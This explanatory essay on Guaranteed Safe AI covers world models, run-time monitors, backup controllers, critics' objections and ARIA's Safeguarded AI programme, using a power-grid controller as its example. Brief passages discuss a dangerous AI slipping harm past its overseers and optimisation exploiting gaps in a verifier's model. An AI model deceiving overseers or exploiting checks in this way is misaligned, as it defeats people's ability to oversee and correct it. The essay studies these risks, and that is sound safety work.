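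Engineers start with the known hazardous scenarios and change the system's design or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable. They also search for unknown hazardous scenarios, for example by driving in varied conditions or running randomised simulations. When they find one, they can treat it like the other known scenarios. On the grid, a transformer failure with a weak customer response is a known hazardous scenario, while a battery surge is unknown until somebody thinks of it or sees it happen.

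This makes the search for missing hazards a definite part of the safety work, which a proof inside a fixed model does not. But nobody can directly count the unknown hazardous scenarios that remain, and Good–Turing estimates of new events don't measure harm.

Engineers can also narrow the problem by specifying an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a system is designed to work. A self-driving car's domain might include mapped motorways in dry weather and exclude snow and city streets, so its designers don't have to model every road. Worden gives the older example of steam locomotives. Because they very rarely leave the rails, their safety case doesn't have to cover streets, fields and beaches.

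Rails keep a train within its domain, but a car has to detect when it is about to leave its own. For the grid, the engineers might allow the AI controller to operate only when all the main lines are working and demand is below 1,100 megawatts and rising by no more than 10 megawatts a minute. These limits could stop the controller operating during a battery surge even if the engineers had never thought of batteries. They would not help if the batteries disturbed the voltage without changing demand much.

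A narrow domain makes the safety case easier, but it also makes the system unavailable more often. If the domain excludes the coldest winter evenings, someone or something else has to run the grid when the risk is highest.

### Checking the model while the system runs

A safety case depends on assumptions that may stop being true after deployment. In the University of York guidance article *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) argues that a deployed system must keep checking whether these assumptions still hold and work out what any change means for safety. For example, a car should detect that visibility has worsened and determine whether it can still drive safely.

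Zou adds that simulations, run-time monitors and safety cases may encode different assumptions about uncertainty and operating limits. If the grid's simulations covered demand rising by 10 megawatts a minute but the monitor allowed 40, the monitor could accept conditions nobody had tested. Zou sets out what is needed but doesn't give a detection method.

A long-established one is the *cumulative sum* method, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. The tariff controller passes verification only if the chance of too weak a customer response is at most 0.3. A simple version of the method could check this assumption as follows:

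1. Start with a score of 0.
2. After each evening peak, record whether the response was too weak.
3. Add 1 to the score if it was, and subtract 1 if it was not, but never go below 0.
4. Raise the alarm and switch to a backup controller when the score reaches 6.

If the peaks are independent, a short calculation gives the average wait for an alarm:

| Chance of a weak response | Average number of peaks before an alarm |
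| --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 747,000 |
| 0.25 | 2,172 |
| 0.3 | 687 |
| 0.4 | 126 |
| 0.6 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 7 |

Alarms in the first three rows are false, since the assumption still holds. With 90 peaks a winter, even a chance of exactly 0.3 would cause a false alarm only about once every seven or eight winters. The method detects a large change fairly quickly, but at a chance of 0.4, where the blackout risk is 0.008 per winter, detection takes well over a winter on average.

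Triggering the alarm at 3 instead of 6 would cut the average delay from 21 peaks to 8 when the chance is 0.6. But when the chance is 0.25, which is within the limit, the lower threshold would cause a false alarm about every 72 peaks, or more than once a winter. Operators who have to switch controllers that often for no reason may start to ignore the alarm.

If the chance jumps to 0.6, the expected blackout risk during the 21 peaks before the alarm is about 0.0028, nearly half the limit for the whole winter. The safety case has to count the risk from this delay as well as the risk after switching.

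For images and other complicated inputs, a monitor usually has to calculate how unfamiliar each input looks. Researchers often set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then count how many unfamiliar ones it misses. This threshold is useful for comparing detectors, but a car that checked ten images a second would reject a familiar one every two seconds on average. Engineers can wait for several suspicious images in a row, but the monitor then takes longer to react. Nearby images also tend to cause the same error, so several in a row may be weaker evidence than they seem.

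No threshold helps if the change doesn't affect what the monitor measures. Batteries that charge after midnight would leave the evening responses unchanged, so the tariff score would stay low until the first surge. A second monitor on overnight demand might detect more batteries charging, but it would give no warning if a software update made them all start at the same moment.

### Switching to a simpler controller

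After an alarm, the system needs a safer way to operate. In the *Simplex architecture*, a complex controller normally runs the system, with a simpler, verified controller as a backup. A third program switches to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe.

Rueß and Burton illustrate the main requirement with emergency braking. Engineers identify a set S of known safe states and prove that braking from any state in S keeps the car within S. The switch to braking must therefore happen before the car leaves S, because even a reliable backup is of little use once the car is too close to stop.

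Suppose a reserve power station takes ten minutes to start, the grid can carry 1,250 megawatts, and engineers expect demand to rise by at most 10 megawatts a minute. They must set the station to start by the time demand reaches 1,150 megawatts. If a battery surge then raises demand by 40 megawatts a minute, the grid will reach its limit in two and a half minutes, long before the station is ready. The station can run without a model of customers, but the decision about when to start it still depends on how fast demand can rise.

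The Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain used a complex software system as its main protection, alongside a simpler hardware system. The software was originally required to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands, but according to Bishop and colleagues, experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review found that, with the hardware system also in place, 1 in 1,000 would be enough for the software. Regulators accepted that figure, and later testing supported it.

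Multiplying the failure probabilities of two such systems without checking for common causes would be a mistake. If each fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail once in a million demands. But if the backup fails in 1% of the cases where the main system fails, both fail once in 100,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini report that separately written programs tend to fail together more often than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are harder for all programmers to handle correctly. An AI controller and its backup could both fail if they relied on the same faulty demand sensor.

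Some systems have no safe way to stop. At Fukushima, the running reactors shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, about 41 minutes before the first tsunami wave arrived. But the fuel continued to produce heat, and the plant needed electricity to cool it.

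## Whether a proof about a model holds in the world

Margins, monitors and backup controllers limit the damage when a world model is wrong. Supporters and critics of guaranteed safe AI agree that a proof about the model covers only the model. Their main dispute is whether anyone can build a model that is close enough to the world for the proof to matter and still simple enough to check.

### Six levels of world model

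Dalrymple and colleagues rank types of world model by how much safety each would provide if built successfully. The right-hand column gives an example for the power grid.

| Level | World model | On the grid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | None, so the assumptions stay hidden in the training data and the code | A controller trained on records of past winters |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect | A neural network that predicts demand and faults |
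| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested by whether it gives enough weight to models people have made | A generator that should give weight to the engineers' own transformer model |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | A model of transformers and customers that engineers have checked line by line |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical law | A model of line currents derived from electromagnetism |
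| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | "The controller never orders more than 400 megawatts through this line" |

Level 5 gives the most safety but works for few specifications. The 400-megawatt claim can hold no matter what customers do, because it concerns only the controller's orders. But no useful limit on blackouts holds in every possible world, since in some worlds a storm brings down every line.

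A *sound abstraction*, the idea behind level 4, leaves out detail but never rules out anything the full laws allow. If the grid can evolve from one physical state to another under the real laws, the model must allow a transition from its description of the first state to its description of the second. A model that records only which band the grid's frequency is in can meet this condition by overestimating the range of possible next frequencies. Dalrymple and colleagues think current physics is accurate enough for this purpose, and expect computation to be a main difficulty.

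Physics is little help in predicting how customers will respond to an electricity tariff. Dalrymple and colleagues expect builders to combine rigorous models of sensors with weaker models of social behaviour. A certificate against blackouts would need both kinds of model, so it could be no more reliable than its model of customers.

Models can meet the requirement to overestimate effects where feasible without making exact predictions. Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, explains that a claim can be accurate without being exact. For example, "The temperature will stay below 50" may be true even if nobody can predict the exact temperature.

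A claim of this sort can cover causes that nobody has listed. Suppose the region has 500,000 households and no household's connection can carry more than 10 kilowatts. Household demand then can't exceed 5,000 megawatts, whether it comes from heaters, batteries or something not yet invented. This limit is sound but useless, because the grid can carry only 1,250 megawatts. If the utility installed meters that held each household to 2 kilowatts at peak times, the limit would fall to 1,000 megawatts and might support a certificate. Changing the grid to make a simple model true may often be easier than predicting what people will buy.

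### The allowance for model error

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a simple allowance for a model that may be wrong. Suppose a specification covers n steps, and the engineers have reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If a policy provably meets the specification in the model, they should believe that it will do so in the real world with probability at least

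(1 − ε)^n.

This is a lower bound on the chance that the model is right at every step. For 1,000 steps, it is about 0.37 if ε is 0.001, and about 0.999 if ε is 0.000001.

The errors need not be independent, but ε must limit the chance of an error at each step given no earlier errors. If ε limits only the average chance of an error at each step, the guarantee weakens to 1 − nε, because errors at different steps might never coincide. The difference is negligible when ε is 0.000001, but when ε is 0.001 the guarantee falls from 0.37 to zero.

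Suppose the grid's engineers have proved that, in their model, the risk of a blackout is at most 0.005 over a winter of 90 evening peaks. If the acceptable limit is 0.006, they can allow 0.001 for model error, or about 1 in 90,000 per peak. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that model errors are this rare would take about 270,000 peaks (3,000 winters) without one, and the engineers would have to notice any error that occurred.

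Engineers have to choose ε before they can use the formula, and they have the least basis for choosing it when the errors are unknown unknowns. They could use the Good–Turing estimate from the operators' log, which put the chance of a new type of event at 0.12% per hour. If every new type counted as a model error, the guarantee for a 2,160-hour winter would be only about 7%. That is far too pessimistic because most new events are harmless, but the estimate doesn't show how many are, so without records from comparable grids, engineers can only guess ε.

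Choosing a policy by searching the model can also raise ε. Suppose the model overlooks a danger in 1% of possible plans, and therefore scores those plans above all the others. A plan picked at random has a 1% chance of being one of them. But among 1,000 independently drawn plans, at least one almost certainly is, and a search for the highest-scoring plan will select it. An error rate measured under the old controller, or on randomly chosen plans, could therefore be far too low for the new controller.

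Dalrymple, writing as davidad, described an early version of the plan in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. In the comments, a reader said the plan relied on a convex set of models "that hopefully contains something pretty close to reality". If a dangerous AI tried to slip a harm past its overseers, at least one model in the set would have to reveal it. The reader also noted that searching for a policy puts adversarial pressure on the theorem.

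### The critics' premises

Ammann singles out two critiques as the most substantive: an essay by Andrew Dickson, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Together with objections from online discussions, they give a case with four premises:

1. The parts of the world where AI could do the most harm are too complex to model.
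2. They include people, whose behaviour nobody can model.
3. Nobody can measure the starting conditions in enough detail.
4. Checking a large AI system against a large model takes too much computation.

If these premises hold, verifiers may still produce valid proofs, but only about systems too simple to matter for the worst risks.

Dickson illustrates complexity with the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified that its software would not fail because of internal bugs. They did not prove that it would land safely, or even that a faulty transistor wouldn't stop the program. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would cut the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

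Dickson thinks biology is much further out of reach. To predict precisely how a new virus would affect people, one would have to simulate a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, over several years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time.

A reader objected that Dickson was attacking a stronger claim than the one Dalrymple and colleagues make, since proving that a DNA synthesiser won't make certain pathogens doesn't require simulating a body. Dalrymple and colleagues give that example, but they also propose a system that would bound the risk from any given DNA sequence, using a model of how molecular structure relates to disease. Dickson's argument is strong against this general bound, but it has little force against a list of forbidden pathogens. However, such a list gives no protection against a dangerous sequence that nobody has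 identified.

Dickson also interprets supporters as promising a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe, who has since become science and technology lead of the UK's Safeguarded AI programme, replied that the approach requires a quantified failure rate, which need not be zero. This corrects Dickson's description, but the difficulty remains because a bound of 1% would also be proved only within a model.

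### People and starting conditions

A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone could produce a sound overestimate of human psychology. Nondeterminism could work on the grid if meters limit how much customers' behaviour can affect it. It is much less promising for a persuasive chatbot, where the harm comes through what people believe. Nobody knows a sound limit on how people might react to an argument, so a verifier that allowed for every reaction would probably reject any chatbot that said anything interesting. Dickson adds that a developer cannot know in advance who will read a chatbot's answer or where they will repost it.

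To show how hard it is to measure starting conditions, Dickson cites a Google project that mapped about a millionth of a human brain. The project took several years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

Ammann replies that only a model that predicts exact outcomes needs exact starting data. A model that allows for a range of starting states can still show that a variable will not exceed some limit. Models can also be useful without fine detail. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that used three extra springs to imitate the soft rubber on the bat, and the robot learned to beat most people. Ammann acknowledges that this simplification has no certified error bound, so the example does not show that a rough model can support a guarantee.

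The reply about ranges works for systems in which small errors shrink over time. Suppose the engineers' estimate of demand could be off by 1 megawatt. If the error halves every hour, they can soon ignore it. But if it doubles every hour, it could reach 1,024 megawatts after ten hours, which is more than the region's peak demand of 1,000 megawatts. A sound model would then have to allow for almost any level of demand.

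Dickson expects guarantees to last only for short periods. Ammann thinks short guarantees could still be valuable, since operators could shut a system down or put it in a safe mode unless it passed verification again. New measurements would then correct the starting data before errors grew too large. But renewing the certificate does not remove the accumulated risk of model error, because 90 daily certificates still cover 90 evening peaks. Renewal helps through what the engineers learn between certificates.

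### Whether the calculation can scale

Hatfield-Dodds argues that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for formal verification tools. A proof that simplifies the arithmetic by treating numbers as exact real numbers may not apply to the program that runs, because computers store rounded numbers.

This is a strong objection to proving things about an entire network, but supporters don't always need to do that. A verifier can check each plan the AI proposes without examining how the AI came up with it. In its May 2026 thesis, the programme also favours *certificates*, mathematical objects that may be hard to find but are much easier to check. An AI system can search for a certificate, and a small trusted program can then check it.

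One kind of certificate gives every state of the grid a score that is never negative and is at least 1 during a blackout. The checker confirms that, from every state in the model, the expected score after the next step is no higher than the current score, which doesn't require tracing every possible winter. If this holds and the score starts at 0.005, the probability of ever reaching a blackout is at most 0.005.

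Certificates make the scaling problem much less serious than the other three. They also make failure visible, because a search that is too hard produces no certificate. davidad claimed that if any of the plan's main hypotheses were false, people would detect this before deployment, so the result would be a flop and not a catastrophe. That is plausible for the hypothesis that verification is feasible, but much less so for the hypothesis that the world model is accurate enough. The search could succeed in a model that leaves out batteries, and everyone would see a valid certificate.

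### Making assumptions explicit

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to all doubts about world models by arguing that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. They add that if nobody can model the world well enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it any other way.

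The point about assumptions is right, and it counts against anyone who rejects formal models but relies on test results without asking whether conditions will stay the same. Explicit assumptions are also easier to criticise. An auditor who sees that a model caps the chance of a weak response at 0.4 can ask why, but has no number to question if the model has no variable for batteries.

In some cases a method that assumes less may be more reliable than a detailed proof. The builders of a sea wall, for example, need an assumption about how high waves can get, but they don't need a complete model of earthquakes. The conclusion that only a detailed proof could ensure safety is therefore too strong.

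Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model only moves the problem, because its supporters must then show that it matches reality. He would prefer that they instead list possible threats and ask why each would or wouldn't be a problem. A world model can still be worthwhile, since engineers can reuse it for many controllers and improve it after each mistake. Listing threats is part of building a good model anyway, and it is the step most likely to reveal a threat such as the batteries.

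Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible if AI systems can pose the most worrying dangers, because those dangers require carrying out complicated plans reliably. This doesn't follow, because a plan needs only one route that works, whereas a safety proof has to cover every route to harm. A dangerous AI's world model might also be accurate but impossible for humans to audit. And a power grid controller can black out a region by accident, without predicting anything very well.

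The guarantees in Guaranteed Safe AI hold only if the model is right, and monitoring a running system checks that condition. Monitoring is therefore useful even with a guarantee, though another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* thought it would be "entirely pointless" if the guarantee were real. The commenter does have a point about the word "guarantee", since many people would take it to mean something unconditional.

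### ARIA's change of direction

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has tried to apply the idea through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. Dalrymple's original thesis avoided much of the critics' case by setting conditions for early applications. Each had to be "known in principle", which excluded problems where scientists lacked a solid shared understanding or couldn't make detailed enough measurements. It also had to be "predictable in principle", so that small differences in starting conditions would not ruin the predictions. Ideally, the only remaining difficulty would be that the system had many moving parts.

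These conditions are sensible for a first demonstration, but they imply that the method would be hard to apply elsewhere, including to several of the threats that worry Dickson most. A power grid's lines and transformers meet the conditions, but it is less clear that its customers do.

The programme originally had separate strands for tools, machine learning and applications. In April 2025 it was funding nine research teams in the applications strand, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). That November, it cancelled the machine-learning strand, which would have given £18 million to one organisation, and later moved the money to tools. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that successive AI models had exceeded expectations. The programme would probably have found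 no team worth funding, because many of the abilities it had planned to develop now seemed likely to be developed anyway.

In 2026 ARIA also dropped a planned second round of applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, while letting existing projects finish. According to the programme's website, the original aim was to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than giving the public general access to it, but faster progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. According to the May 2026 thesis, timely international agreement on using AI only behind verified safeguards had also become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. Dalrymple also wanted an earlier impact and noted that feedback comes much faster in information technology.

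These reasons do not include world models proving too hard to build, so the change does not show that the critics were right. But cancelling the second round removed what might have been the best test of their claim. The change also moved the programme into software, where the critics' premises are weakest, because software is already a formal system and a proof about it needs a much smaller model of the outside world. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds both support verifying software.

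The change is also awkward for Dickson's prediction that AI would not help enough with modelling until it was superintelligent, and that this would be too late. He did expect AI to help with proofs, and ARIA is now relying on AI agents to produce them in large numbers. Faster proof-writing does not show whether these agents can also find an important mechanism that human modellers have missed.

### Results so far

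The best practical evidence that proofs can hold outside a model comes from software. The May 2026 thesis cites an earlier programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter that carried people. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. The proofs about those systems could be correct and still not cover such attacks.

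ARIA is giving £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, ARIA's account of the funding call, describes eight-week sprints, after which teams can adjust their ambitions. The projects should soon show how large a piece of software AI can help to verify, but they will provide less evidence about how well anyone can model a hospital or a power grid.

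A project on pharmaceutical supply chains is one of the earlier applications highlighted on the website. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply processes and identified promising applications. By late 2026 it was working with companies to build and test them. This work is useful preparation, but it does not yet show whether a proven bound holds in a working supply chain.

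Even a good bound may not apply to the system in use. Dickson asks how the owner of a DNA synthesiser could know that their machine matches the one described in the proof, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. The May 2026 thesis treats this as an open problem that cryptography and supply-chain security might help solve. Inspecting hardware may solve part of it, but people who use an AI service over the internet would also need evidence that the company is running the system it verified.

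For scientific models, such as those of climate or epidemics, the thesis suggests that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. Checking for consistency would still catch errors worth finding, for example if a weather model predicted a freezing evening while the grid model assumed a mild one. But it would miss an omission that both models shared, such as leaving out the batteries, even if they agreed about the temperature.
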